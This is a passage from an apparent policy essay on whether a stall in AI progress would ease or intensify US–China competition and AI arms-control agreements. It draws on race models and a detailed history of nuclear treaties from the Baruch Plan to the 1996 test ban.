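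Another reply is that governments may sign more readily when less is at stake, as they sometimes have with weapons of little military value. Leicht's own example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which halted a race to build warships. The race stopped when Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships, after reasonable arguments had failed to stop it in the four years following the First World War. A plateau caused by a collapse in funding might have a similar effect on AI, since governments would be paying heavily for small gains. An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, adds that governments would not need to take desperate steps to win a race if they had more time before powerful AI arrives.

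Lower stakes may not be enough to produce an agreement. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that lasting international rules for AI may emerge only in a crisis, when the political damage from doing nothing clearly outweighs the drawbacks of coordinating. In a plateau, governments would give up less by accepting limits, but they would also face less blame for having none. They might still sign up to a hotline, which is cheap. Inspections of data centres would remain intrusive, and leaders would find it hard to defend them as protection against an advance that nobody was making.

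A plateau that came with a financial crash would be turbulent. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) treats such a crash as an opportunity to reform the technology industry. In an interview with Tech Policy Press, Ramzanali urged people to work out the policies beforehand, because officials in a crisis have no capacity for big ideas. Those reforms would concern companies and markets more than treaties, but the same advice applies to international agreements. Leicht recommends that researchers draft short, self-contained international proposals now, which leaders could adopt at a late-night crisis meeting. That work needs little public attention, so it could continue through a plateau if someone funded it.

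## The view that a plateau intensifies competition

Governments might respond to a plateau by competing harder. People who expect this describe two kinds of competition, either of which could happen without the other. Rivals might spend heavily, and in secret, on finding the breakthrough that would end the plateau. Or they might enter an adoption race to spread the AI systems they already have through markets, allied countries and armed forces. A secret search would directly undermine a limit on development. An adoption race could coexist with such a limit, but it would make governments less willing to restrict how they use existing systems.

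### Eight possible worlds

The most developed account of how competition would change comes from Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay in the magazine Foreign Affairs. Jake Sullivan was US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman is a law student who previously built AI systems for the US government. They ask three questions about the future:

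- Will AI advance to superintelligence, far outpacing people and improving itself, or will it be "bounded and jagged", meaning that it hits limits, at least for a while, and performs unevenly across tasks?
- Will rivals find a breakthrough easy to copy, for example by stealing a model or training a weaker one to imitate it, or will catching up be slow and expensive?
- Is China racing to the frontier, or concentrating on adoption because it expects to imitate American advances later?

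Two possible answers to each question give eight worlds.

| World | AI progress | Catching up | Is China racing? | What the essay expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Yes | Something between an arms race and a space race; a restraint agreement is plausible but fragile |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | No | The US leads alone and can more comfortably slow down by itself |
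| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Yes | Dangerous systems spread widely; a restraint agreement is hard to enforce but more viable |
| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | No | The US has a brief lead; holding back is more attractive, though China might race in secret |
| 5 | Bounded and jagged | Hard | Yes | A long innovation race, with more attention to misuse and adoption |
| 6 | Bounded and jagged | Hard | No | A comfortable American lead, with time for safety and accountability |
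| 7 | Bounded and jagged | Easy | Yes | A race to spread AI systems abroad |
| 8 | Bounded and jagged | Easy | No | A race over deployment, like the one over 5G mobile networks |

Sullivan and Feldman discuss an agreement between the United States and China to restrain development only in Worlds One and Three. In World One, both countries fear losing control of superintelligence, but each could gain so much by cheating that the agreement would be hard to sustain. In World Three, they have more reason to cooperate because they also fear that terrorists and rogue states will copy the technology, and a cheater's lead would be shorter.

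They propose no such agreement in the four bounded worlds. In World Five, the main risks are misuse in biology, cyberattacks and war, rather than loss of control. Governments could still make agreements about those risks, but these would limit how systems are used or who has access to them, not the building of better systems.

A plateau would look like one of the bounded worlds while it lasted, but it could turn out to be a delay before one of the others. Sullivan and Feldman advise governments to choose the world they think most likely, prepare for the most dangerous ones as well, and adjust as evidence arrives. A government that followed this advice would keep funding frontier research through a plateau. Its rival would see the spending and might do the same.

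Of the three answers, the one about China's intentions is the hardest to establish. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that China is not obviously trying, at least in public, to beat the United States to superintelligence. But it also warns that China may feel compelled to race if others come to believe it is already racing. During a plateau, American officials might interpret China's investment in ordinary AI products as preparation for a breakthrough, and so bring about the race they feared.

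### The search for the next breakthrough

A long plateau could be dangerous because nobody would know how close anyone else was to ending it. The political scientist Sarah Kreps makes a version of this argument in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers published by the research organisation RAND. She thinks the uncertain period before artificial general intelligence is more dangerous than its arrival. Governments can count missiles, but much AI progress is hidden in datasets, private code and company data centres. When states can't judge a rival's abilities, they tend to assume the worst. Kreps compares this with the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to repeated crises between the United States and the Soviet Union.

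Kreps concludes that fast and fairly open development would be safer than slow and secretive development. In the same collection, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues that speed is the danger. Brundage notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have policies that allow them to relax safeguards if competitors do. Outside testers now often get only days or weeks with a new model, Brundage adds, whereas companies sometimes used to hold models back for months. If Brundage is right, a plateau should reduce the pressure to cut corners. The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because Kreps assumes that governments can observe some signs of progress, such as test results and the scale of training. By Kreps's reasoning, a plateau would be much less dangerous if companies kept publishing that information.

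The race for the atomic bomb offers some evidence that a plateau in AI might begin fairly openly, with secrecy increasing once somebody had a promising idea. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reports that estimates in 1939 and 1940 of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. While success was this uncertain, American, Soviet and German scientists published important results on nuclear fission. American scientists began to conceal their work as a bomb came to seem achievable, and by 1944 the Manhattan Project's total spending had reached 0.4% of US GDP.

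Uncertainty about a rival can intensify competition even where uncertainty about the technology would dampen it. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rapidly built more missiles. By 1961, when it discovered the mistake, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Governments in an AI plateau would face both kinds of uncertainty, because they would not know what would work or what their rivals had tried.

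#### An illustration of the temptation to cheat

A rough measure of the temptation to break a development limit is the product of three factors: the yearly chance that a secret programme finds a breakthrough, the value of the resulting lead, and how long the lead lasts. The numbers in this table are invented to show how these factors interact.

| Situation | Chance per year | Value of lead per year | Length of lead (years) | Temptation |
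|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | 50% | 4 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Plateau; next advance is easy to copy | 10% | 4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Plateau; next advance is small but hard to copy | 10% | 1 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Plateau; next advance is hard to copy | 10% | 4 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Plateau with a large overhang; next advance is hard to copy | 10% | 10 | 3 | 3.0 |

Here the plateau makes a breakthrough five times less likely, so the temptation to cheat rises only if the lead's value multiplied by its length grows more than fivefold, from 2 to above 10. If a secret programme had a downside of 0.5 a year, including the risk of discovery, a government would want to cheat during fast progress and in the last two plateaus, but not in the first two.

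The cause of the plateau affects all three numbers. A small team might find a missing idea without attracting attention, whereas new chip factories are hard to hide. Overhang raises the value of a lead, because the winner could immediately apply the new method on a large scale. That value may still be limited. The political scientist James Fearon argues in the RAND collection that even a state with a huge AI advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

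How long the lead lasts depends on what the follower did during the plateau. *Agreements Have a Clock* finds that a follower closes a gap faster if it relies little on ideas spreading from the leader. Continuing research is therefore insurance even for a government that does not intend to break an agreement, but it also makes that government harder to trust.

Fast detection makes cheating less tempting by shortening the cheater's head start. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models a state deciding whether to break an agreement and start a race. Keeping the agreement is worth 1, winning the race might be worth 2, and a catastrophe is worth 0. A state that cheats first has about a 50% chance of winning if the other side notices quickly, and a higher chance if it doesn't. Suppose that losing is also worth 0 and that the race has a 20% chance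 of ending in catastrophe. With quick detection, cheating is worth 0.8, less than the 1 from keeping the agreement. If slow detection raised the chance of winning to 90%, cheating would be worth 1.44.

A low yearly chance also adds up. At 10% a year, a rival has a 41% chance of finding the breakthrough within five years. Two governments that each saw little reason to cheat could therefore become steadily more worried about each other.

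### What race models say about time and knowledge

Economists and other modellers have studied whether longer races are safer. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) simulate teams that compete over many rounds. In their main example, each round brings a benefit of 4 units and the winner gets a final prize of 10,000. Teams that ignore safety move 1.5 times as fast, but risk losing everything they have earned in a setback. Over time, teams imitate the most successful competitors.

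In a race of 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 units per round, far more than the regular benefit, and unsafe teams take over unless the chance of a setback is above about 78%. When the chance is between 33% and 78%, all teams would do better if everyone were careful, but competition rewards the careless ones. In a race of a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 units per round. Careful teams, and teams that stay careful as long as their competitors do, do best if setbacks are fairly likely or unsafe teams often get caught. If setbacks are unlikely, Han and colleagues find that teams in a long race are too cautious for society's good.

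A plateau that everyone expected to last would resemble the longer race, so it should favour safety. But teams in the model always know how many rounds remain. In a real plateau, one discovery could make a long race short, and a team that suspected this might act as though the finish were already near.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager study how much a small lead matters in a race, which they call decisiveness. In their model, two states each divide their effort between safety and performance. The winner deploys the technology, and the less effort it has put into safety, the more likely a disaster that harms both. A state that leads by 0.1 on the model's performance scale has a 52% chance of winning if decisiveness is 1, 73% if it is 10, and over 99% if it is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety is more tempting when a small gain in performance can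 settle the race.

By this reasoning, a plateau caused by a missing idea should be fairly safe, because finding the idea would depend heavily on luck and extra effort would do little to improve a state's chances. A plateau caused by a shortage of chips could be riskier, because if everyone knew how to build the next system, whichever country got enough chips first would probably win.

Decisiveness also determines whether governments should reveal how advanced they are. Openness calms rivals who discover that they are far apart, but rivals who discover that they are close may cut back on safety to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the calming effect is larger when decisiveness is low. In one of their simulations, openness becomes more dangerous than secrecy once decisiveness passes about 6. So publishing test results might reduce tension in the middle of a plateau but increase it near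 the end, when the next step had become clear. The model keeps decisiveness fixed and assumes that both sides know it, so it does not show how rivals would behave as decisiveness rose.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that face a risk of disaster whenever the more advanced one gets ahead of what safety research can handle. As in Grace's games, the firms race if the risk is low and hold back if it is high, in this case to the pace of safety research. In between, either outcome is stable. Economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

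Faster safety research lowers these boundaries. The following figures use the profits from Fudenberg and Koh's examples and assume a constant disaster rate whenever AI is ahead of safety research. If safety research moves at half the maximum speed of AI development, firms only race when the disaster rate is below 0.5, and only hold back when it is above 1. If it moves at nine tenths of that speed, the boundaries fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a disaster rate of 0.3 would lead to restraint instead of a race. A plateau would have a similar effect if safety research continued while AI development slowed. But once safety research had fully caught up, the firms would see no danger in developing at full speed until they reached the limit again.

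Hidden progress makes restraint harder in this model. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms can sustain restraint only if each finds out soon enough what the other has built. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that when firms can stop permanently, it can make sense for neither ever to stop if each would take too long to learn that the other had stopped. A plateau would probably lengthen that delay, because restraint is harder to recognise when nobody is making progress.

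A plateau could also improve some conditions for cooperation while worsening others. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose between racing to superintelligence and halting its development. Mutual restraint becomes easier when the states doubt that superintelligence is possible, and when the winner's advantage is smaller. Racing becomes more likely when the states are almost equal, or when they worry less about catastrophe. A plateau might bring all four changes, and Roussel and colleagues give no reason to expect that the first two would outweigh the others.

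### The race to spread existing systems

An adoption race can begin without a plateau. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that in April 2026 four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese. It attributes their popularity to low prices and demand for capable open models. Among users of the coding tool Cursor, the most popular model changed almost every month in 2025. OpenRouter's customers are only part of the market, but these figures suggest that building a system first does not guarantee that people will keep using it.

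During a plateau, companies would have fewer technical advantages to sell, so price, financing and reliability would matter more. Sullivan and Feldman recommend that in World Seven the United States should help its firms build data centres and networks abroad, and perhaps release safe versions of important systems openly. These policies would make some safety agreements harder. Governments cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, and a state trying to win customers would be reluctant to accept restrictions that its competitor might ignore.

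The race would also involve more countries. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that the United States had about 75% of the world's computing performance in AI clusters in May 2025 and China had 15%. The European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea hope that spreading AI through their economies will matter at least as much as inventing it. A plateau would improve their prospects. It might also make agreement harder, since Han and colleagues find that unsafe behaviour wins under a wider range of conditions when more teams compete.

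Armed forces have their own reasons to adopt existing AI quickly. RAND's *For Geopolitics, What AI Can't Do Will Be as Important* (2025) gives the example of Ukraine, where jamming can cut a drone's link to its operator. The obvious response is to let the drone choose and attack targets by itself. The commentary also warns that a military system can be worse than useless if it gives its users false confidence. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, partly because its crew misread a badly designed display. Years without new models would give armed forces time to test such systems properly, unless they felt obliged to deploy them before a rival did.

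Some of that pressure might come from countries that had just caught up. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of states deciding whether to use a risky technology, finds that when rivals are only moderately hostile, the state that is behind uses the technology only if it catches up. A plateau would make catching up easier, so it could increase the number of states using dangerous systems even if no system improved. Theory alone does not settle whether catching up also makes rivals more hostile, and the computing rivalry of the 1980s is a better guide.

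### A forecast in which competition fades

The opposing forecast is the "Plateau" scenario in Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*. In it, progress has stalled by late 2026 and talk of an AI arms race has largely faded. Officials and defence analysts no longer believe that AI will provide a decisive military advantage. The United States and China keep investing in AI for cyber operations, but as one priority among many. Their relations remain tense and their trade war continues despite the calmer view of AI. The main international achievement is growing support for a voluntary framework on biological security, which addresses misuse but does not limit development.

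That plateau did not occur, so the scenario's central assumption about officials remains untested. Governments would plausibly compete less for a technology they didn't think would be decisive, as the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues also implies. But the scenario assumes that both governments conclude this at about the same time, whereas the fear of a secret breakthrough comes from not knowing what the other side believes.

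Both endings of the scenario begin in early 2027, when the leading company makes a last large gamble by training a system with five times the compute of any public model. In one, the system is only slightly better, share prices collapse and society gradually adapts to useful but limited AI. In the other, the gamble succeeds, but policymakers largely overlook its implications because they see it as an isolated success. Rivals hire away the company's researchers, and within four months another firm releases a comparable model that anyone can download. Hackers remove its safeguards, and a wave of cyberattacks follows. The United States, the European Union and China then hurriedly pass matching laws against publishing powerful models, but the next global summit draws mostly Western countries.

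In this second ending, companies keep searching for a breakthrough after governments have stopped competing for one. An agreement that bound only state programmes would not have prevented this.

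## Whether nuclear agreements followed danger or technical maturity

The three views differ over what brings rivals to sign. If rivals sign out of fear, a plateau would remove their main reason to negotiate, but it would help if they sign because the technology has settled. Nuclear weapons provide a rough test, because Washington and Moscow negotiated over them for half a century, sometimes while the weapons were changing quickly and sometimes after improvements had become small. There are few cases, and several things usually changed at once, so it is easier to rule out explanations than to prove one.

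### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In September 1944, before the first atomic bomb test, the American wartime science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant predicted that other countries would catch up with the United States and Britain within about four years. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they expected an arms race in ever bigger bombs unless governments agreed to prevent secret research and surprise attacks.

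The financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations in June 1946. An international authority would have controlled the materials and plants needed to make atomic weapons, and no country could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, instead proposed banning nuclear weapons first and then adopting measures to enforce the ban. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the United States would not give up its bombs without adequate controls, because it was demobilising quickly and feared the Soviet troops in Europe. The Soviet Union would not give up its veto. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto blocked it in the Security Council.

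Cables published in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that Stalin's position shifted slightly in November 1946, when he agreed that his diplomats should call for permanent international inspection. But in August 1945 he had launched a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, much as Bush and Conant had predicted.

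Hiroshima had shown everyone the danger of nuclear weapons, and the technology was advancing fast, but neither led to an agreement. The Soviet Union was behind, expected to catch up, and did not want to lock in its disadvantage. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, argues that the Soviets would not discuss limits until they had caught up in strategic forces. If an AI plateau left one country clearly ahead, a rival that thought it could close the gap might refuse limits for the same reason.

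### Three years without tests, 1958–1961

Nuclear weapons improved quickly in the 1950s. The Soviet Union exploded a thermonuclear device in 1953, only a year after the United States. An American test in 1954 yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 8, and its fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Public fear was mostly about fallout. By 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had carried out 321 tests between them, according to *Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009).

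The halt in testing that followed is the nearest nuclear equivalent of a pause in AI development. At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing, putting political pressure on Washington to do the same. A panel of American scientists led by the physicist Hans Bethe had just concluded that a ban would suit the United States. According to Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003), the panel expected the country to be ahead in nearly all weight classes by the end of the year, with only some small, light weapons and so-called clean ones still short of their best possible performance. In November Bethe told the acting secretary of state that the United States already had weapons of "every type in every yield".

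In 1958, officials on the side that was ahead were already arguing that the technology was mature enough to stop testing. The Atomic Energy Commission, the Pentagon and the physicist Edward Teller, whose laboratory wanted to develop small battlefield weapons, disagreed. President Eisenhower complained that the commission's position led only to an endless arms race, and in August he offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did too. All three countries hurried through a last series of tests before negotiations opened in Geneva on 31 October.

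The halt lasted almost three years, and the negotiators used some of that time well. Experts from both sides had agreed that summer that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons, which gave the talks a technical basis. Then new American data suggested that small explosions were much harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. Soviet scientists were right to challenge the data, because the US Air Force had greatly overestimated how often small earthquakes occur in the Soviet Union. The Air Force's work was so secret that nobody found the mistake for several years.

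Even so, by the spring of 1960 the two sides had agreed on the outline of a ban on all tests except small underground ones, which they would suspend temporarily. They still had to settle the number of inspections and the length of the suspension. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, which ended the chance of settling both questions at that month's Paris summit. The two sides had come close to a treaty during the quiet years, but an incident unrelated to testing undid much of their progress.

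In July 1961, with President Kennedy's advisers worried that the Soviet Union was testing in secret, Americans favoured new tests by two to one. Khrushchev, under pressure from his own military and in the middle of a crisis over Berlin, resumed testing on 1 September. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* reports 31 Soviet tests in three months, including the largest explosion in history, at 58 megatons. This pace suggests that Soviet laboratories had been preparing well before the announcement. By the end of 1962 the two superpowers had tested more than 200 weapons in 16 months, compared with 321 in the previous thirteen years. An overhang might produce a similar burst at the end of an AI plateau, but governments could not end a plateau caused by a missing idea simply by deciding to, as they ended the pause in testing.

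### The hotline and the limited test ban, 1963

The Berlin crisis helped end a pause in nuclear testing, while the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 helped bring about a treaty. Each side had hoped to win the contest over Berlin, but after the Cuban crisis, both Kennedy and Khrushchev believed they had nearly blundered into a nuclear war.

The first result was a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow, known as the hotline. The idea predated the crisis. The Federation of American Scientists' *Hot Line Agreements* traces such proposals through both sides' disarmament drafts of 1962, where they were part of programmes for complete disarmament that neither side would accept whole. In December the United States suggested adopting them separately, and the two governments signed the hotline agreement in June 1963, eight months after the crisis. It limited no weapons and required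 each government only to maintain its part of the link. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* calls the timing "no coincidence". Washington used the link to explain its fleet's movements during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, and the parties modernised it three times between 1971 and 1988.

The test ban was harder to negotiate. The United States had cut its demand for inspections from 20 a year to between eight and ten, and Kennedy would consider five. Khrushchev offered two or three. Even after a scare that had brought the world close to war, the two governments could not settle a difference of two or three inspections a year. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was.

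Negotiators reached a nuclear test ban treaty by leaving out underground tests, which would have required inspectors. In 1959, 1961 and 1962, the United States had suggested banning tests only in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but Khrushchev rejected the idea until the late spring of 1963. In June, Kennedy called for an end to the Cold War in a speech that Khrushchev praised. After eight years of intermittent talks, diplomats then agreed on a treaty in 12 days in Moscow.

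Kennedy and Khrushchev had motives besides fear. Kennedy thought as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and he hoped a test ban would slow them down, especially China. Khrushchev was quarrelling with China, and the American negotiator thought he wanted to isolate it.

The treaty restricted each side less than it appeared to. Underground testing was more expensive, but it let both continue to develop weapons. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty made underground tests routine and so helped the superpowers' arms programmes. The American military chiefs accepted it only after the White House had met their conditions on further testing. The treaty did end atmospheric testing by the three signatories, and with it most of the fallout they were producing. France and China, whose weapons were less advanced, refused to sign. France conducted 50 atmospheric tests in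 the Pacific, and China continued its own until 1980.

The Cuban Missile Crisis seems to have hurried governments into agreements that were already drafted and required no inspections. This supports Leicht's advice to draft short international proposals in advance. But if the next AI crisis had a similar effect, it would be more likely to produce a communication channel for incidents or a partial ban than verified limits on development.

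### The missile treaty of 1987

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty offers the clearest comparison, because negotiators first failed and then succeeded in reaching an agreement on the same weapons. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began to replace old missiles aimed at Western Europe with the SS-20, which was mobile, more accurate and quicker to launch, and carried three warheads. In response, NATO decided in 1979 to deploy 572 American missiles while offering to negotiate. Of these, 108 were Pershing II ballistic missiles, which could reach the western edge of Moscow by American estimates, and 464 were cruise missiles.

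*The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (Bohlen, Burns and colleagues, 2012), by four former American officials, recounts the negotiations, which began in November 1981. President Reagan proposed that neither side have any intermediate-range missiles, which most analysts thought Moscow would never accept. The Soviet Union wanted to count British and French weapons on the American side. It walked out in November 1983, when the first American Pershing missiles reached West Germany, and returned in March 1985. In December 1987, Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty very close to Reagan's original proposal.

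The missiles under negotiation in 1987 were essentially those of 1983, so the pace of technology cannot explain the different result. Two other things had changed. The American missiles had arrived in Europe, so the Soviet Union could no longer hope that protesters would keep them out. And Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, doubted that a failing economy could support so much military spending. Public alarm does not explain the timing well either. Europe's anti-nuclear movements were losing momentum by the end of 1984, when the Soviet Union began to signal that it would return to the talks.

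Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and destroyed 2,692 of them within three years. The Soviet Union gave up more missiles and also accepted inspections at short notice, after resisting intrusive ones for decades. Bohlen and colleagues point out that both countries could give up these missiles because they kept their longer-range weapons. An AI agreement might likewise be easier to reach if it banned one kind of system and left each side with others that made it feel secure.

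The INF Treaty bound only two countries, the United States and Russia. Eric Edelman, a former American defence official, describes its collapse in a 2021 paper for CSBA, a Washington think tank. China, Pakistan and others built missiles that the treaty barred Russia from having. Russia complained about this from 2005, then secretly developed a forbidden missile, and the United States withdrew in August 2019. If more countries reached the frontier during an AI plateau, they could strain a deal between Washington and Beijing in the same way.

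### The comprehensive test ban, 1996

Between 1963 and the 1990s the superpowers agreed only to cap underground tests at 150 kilotons. Talks on a complete ban between 1977 and 1980 failed, and a 19-month Soviet halt to testing in the 1980s did not lead to one. By the time negotiations on a complete ban opened in January 1994, the nuclear powers had carried out more than 2,000 tests, the Cold War was over, and Russia, the United States and France had suspended testing.

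The best evidence that tests had lost much of their value is an American law in force from 1993, described in diplomats' recollections collected by ADST (2016), an American oral history association. The law allowed at most 15 more tests, only to check that existing weapons were safe and reliable, and called for a treaty by the end of September 1996. Congress had decided that the country did not need new types of weapon badly enough to keep testing them.

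The weapons laboratories were less sure. The US Department of Energy would vouch for the arsenal for only ten years without tests, so American negotiators asked for a right to leave the treaty after ten years, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. France and Britain wanted an exception for safety tests. All three dropped these demands during 1995. China and France also held more tests that year, and China did not stop until 1996, which suggests that they wanted to learn what they could before the ban. The prospect of a limit had also sped up testing in 1958.

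Leaders did not fear imminent war in these years, but countries without nuclear weapons pressed for a test ban in return for extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which was up for renewal in 1995. They worried that the nuclear powers would lose interest once they had the extension. The Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1995) reports that they wanted a finished treaty by April of that year and that the nuclear powers resisted any timetable. Johnson also gives much of the credit to campaigners who kept the issue alive. The test ban treaty was ready for signature in September 1996, two years and eight months after talks began.

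The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force. First, 44 named states must ratify it, and nine had not done so by the end of 2008. The US Senate voted it down in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, according to Wikipedia's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. Yet none of the five original nuclear powers has tested since 1996. Only India and Pakistan, in 1998, and North Korea, most recently in 2017, have tested since then (Peace and Health Blog, 2026). The main powers have stopped testing for thirty years without a binding treaty, which fits the idea that they had little left to learn from explosions, though fear of prompting others to test probably helped.

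### Two routes to agreement

| Case | How fast the weapons were changing | Danger as leaders saw it | What each side gave up | Length of talks | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Very fast | High, but Moscow also feared an American monopoly | Nothing | Six months, with almost no real bargaining | Everything |
| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | Fast | Mainly fallout and a bad reputation abroad | Tests, for almost three years | Seven months to arrange; over three years of treaty talks failed | Inspections and preparations for new tests |
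| Hotline, 1963 | Fast | Very high after Cuba | Almost nothing | Six months from the American proposal | All weapons |
| Limited test ban, 1963 | Fast | Very high after Cuba | Tests in the air, in space and under water; the hope of a complete ban | Eight years, then 12 days | Underground tests; France and China |
| Missile treaty, 1987 | New missiles, but the same ones throughout the talks | High in 1983; accounts differ about 1987 | All ground-launched missiles of medium range | Six years, with a 15-month break | Longer-range weapons; other countries' missiles |
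| Comprehensive test ban, 1996 | Slowly | Low between the main powers; concern about new nuclear states | All test explosions | Two years and eight months | Entry into force; existing arsenals |

The 1963 agreements came quickly after a scare, but they left out whatever the parties had been unable to settle beforehand. The 1996 ban followed a decline in the value of testing. It covered much more and included a worldwide monitoring system, but it came only after the main powers had built enormous arsenals.

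Neither danger nor technical maturity has reliably led to nuclear agreements. The shock of the atomic bombings in 1945 did not save the Baruch Plan, and the Berlin crisis made agreement harder. Bethe thought as early as 1958 that the United States had little need for further tests, but a treaty banning all tests took another 38 years. The pace of technology made no difference to the INF Treaty of 1987.

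A plateau in AI would only partly resemble the technical maturity that nuclear weapons had reached by 1996. The nuclear powers could have kept testing then but judged that they would gain little. If AI progress stalled for lack of an idea, governments would be unable to advance but might still value the next advance very highly, as the Soviet Union valued the bomb in 1946. The comparison with 1996 works better if progress stops after AI systems can already do most of what governments want.

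### Political change as a cause

Technology and fear leave much of the timing of arms control agreements unexplained. For *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), the political scientist Jane Vaynman studied about 225 such agreements since 1713. She argues that rivals are more likely to sign when political upheaval in one country, such as a new leader, a changed cabinet or public unrest, makes the other less sure what to expect from it.

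Uncertainty usually makes cooperation harder, but Vaynman describes two ways it can lead to an agreement. Governments that expect each other to behave well may rely on an informal understanding until a new doubt leads them to hedge by writing it down and exchanging some information. Governments that expect each other to cheat sign nothing, but if they become less certain of this, they may risk an agreement, though only with strict monitoring.

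Some invented numbers illustrate both paths. Suppose an agreement is worth 5 to a government if its rival complies and −5 if the rival cheats, while having no agreement is worth 0. Exchanging reports imposes a burden of 0.2 and reduces the loss from cheating to 4. Inspections impose a burden of 1 and reduce that loss to 2.

| Believed chance that the rival will cheat | Informal understanding | Treaty with reports | Treaty with inspections | Best choice |
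|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.3 | Informal understanding |
| 30% | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 | Treaty with reports |
| 50% | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Treaty with inspections |
| 90% | −4.0 | −3.3 | −2.3 | No agreement |

A government is hedging if it moves from 10% to 30%, but taking a risk if it moves from 90% to 50%. In the second case, it thinks a deal is worth trying because it has become less sure, not because it has come to trust its rival.

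Vaynman's main example is the missile treaty. In September 1987 Reagan's advisers met with him in a Miami hotel room and argued about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's falling popularity and his party's losses in the 1986 elections. In December the two governments signed the treaty, which had stricter inspections than any before it, as the theory would predict.

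Governments change far more often than they sign arms control agreements, so upheaval cannot be enough by itself. Kennedy, for example, took office in 1961, the year the moratorium collapsed. Vaynman claims only that upheaval makes agreements more likely on average. Edelman explains the many agreements signed between 1988 and 1998 more simply, by the fading Soviet threat and good relations. On this view, governments sign when they doubt each other less. This fits the 1996 ban better than Vaynman's theory does, though Vaynman's is the better fit for the 1987 treaty.

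Arms control does not require good relations, however. Egel and Vaynman (2021) point out in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that states have signed agreements in tense periods, as in 1987, and in calm ones, as with the SALT I limits of 1972 and the Moscow Treaty of 2002. They conclude that there is no perfect moment for arms control. Talks often outlast the leaders and political climate under which they began, and agreements from calm years can still be useful when relations sour. By this reasoning, governments should not put off AI talks until a plateau arrives, or abandon them when one does.

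Vaynman's theory does not include the pace of technology, but the example above shows how a plateau could affect agreements. Suppose AI became less important and the stakes halved, so that an agreement was worth 2.5 if the rival complied and −2.5 if it cheated. If the burden of inspections stayed the same, a treaty that relied on them would be worth −0.25 to a government that thought its rival equally likely to comply or cheat. A treaty with reports would be worth 0.05, which is barely enough to justify signing it. Lower stakes would thus favour the lighter kinds of agreement.

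A long plateau would also leave more time for political change. Any four-year period includes an American presidential election, and a plateau that began with a financial crash could unsettle governments in both countries. If Vaynman is right, such political changes would give negotiators openings that the plateau alone would not.

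## What happened to treaties on technologies that stalled

Nuclear weapons improved, at varying speeds, through most of the half century in which governments negotiated over them. Governments have also made agreements about technologies that fell short of high expectations, and these are closer to AI during a plateau. These cases show whether disappointment made agreement easy, and some also show whether the agreement lasted once the technology began to improve again.

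### Bombs from balloons

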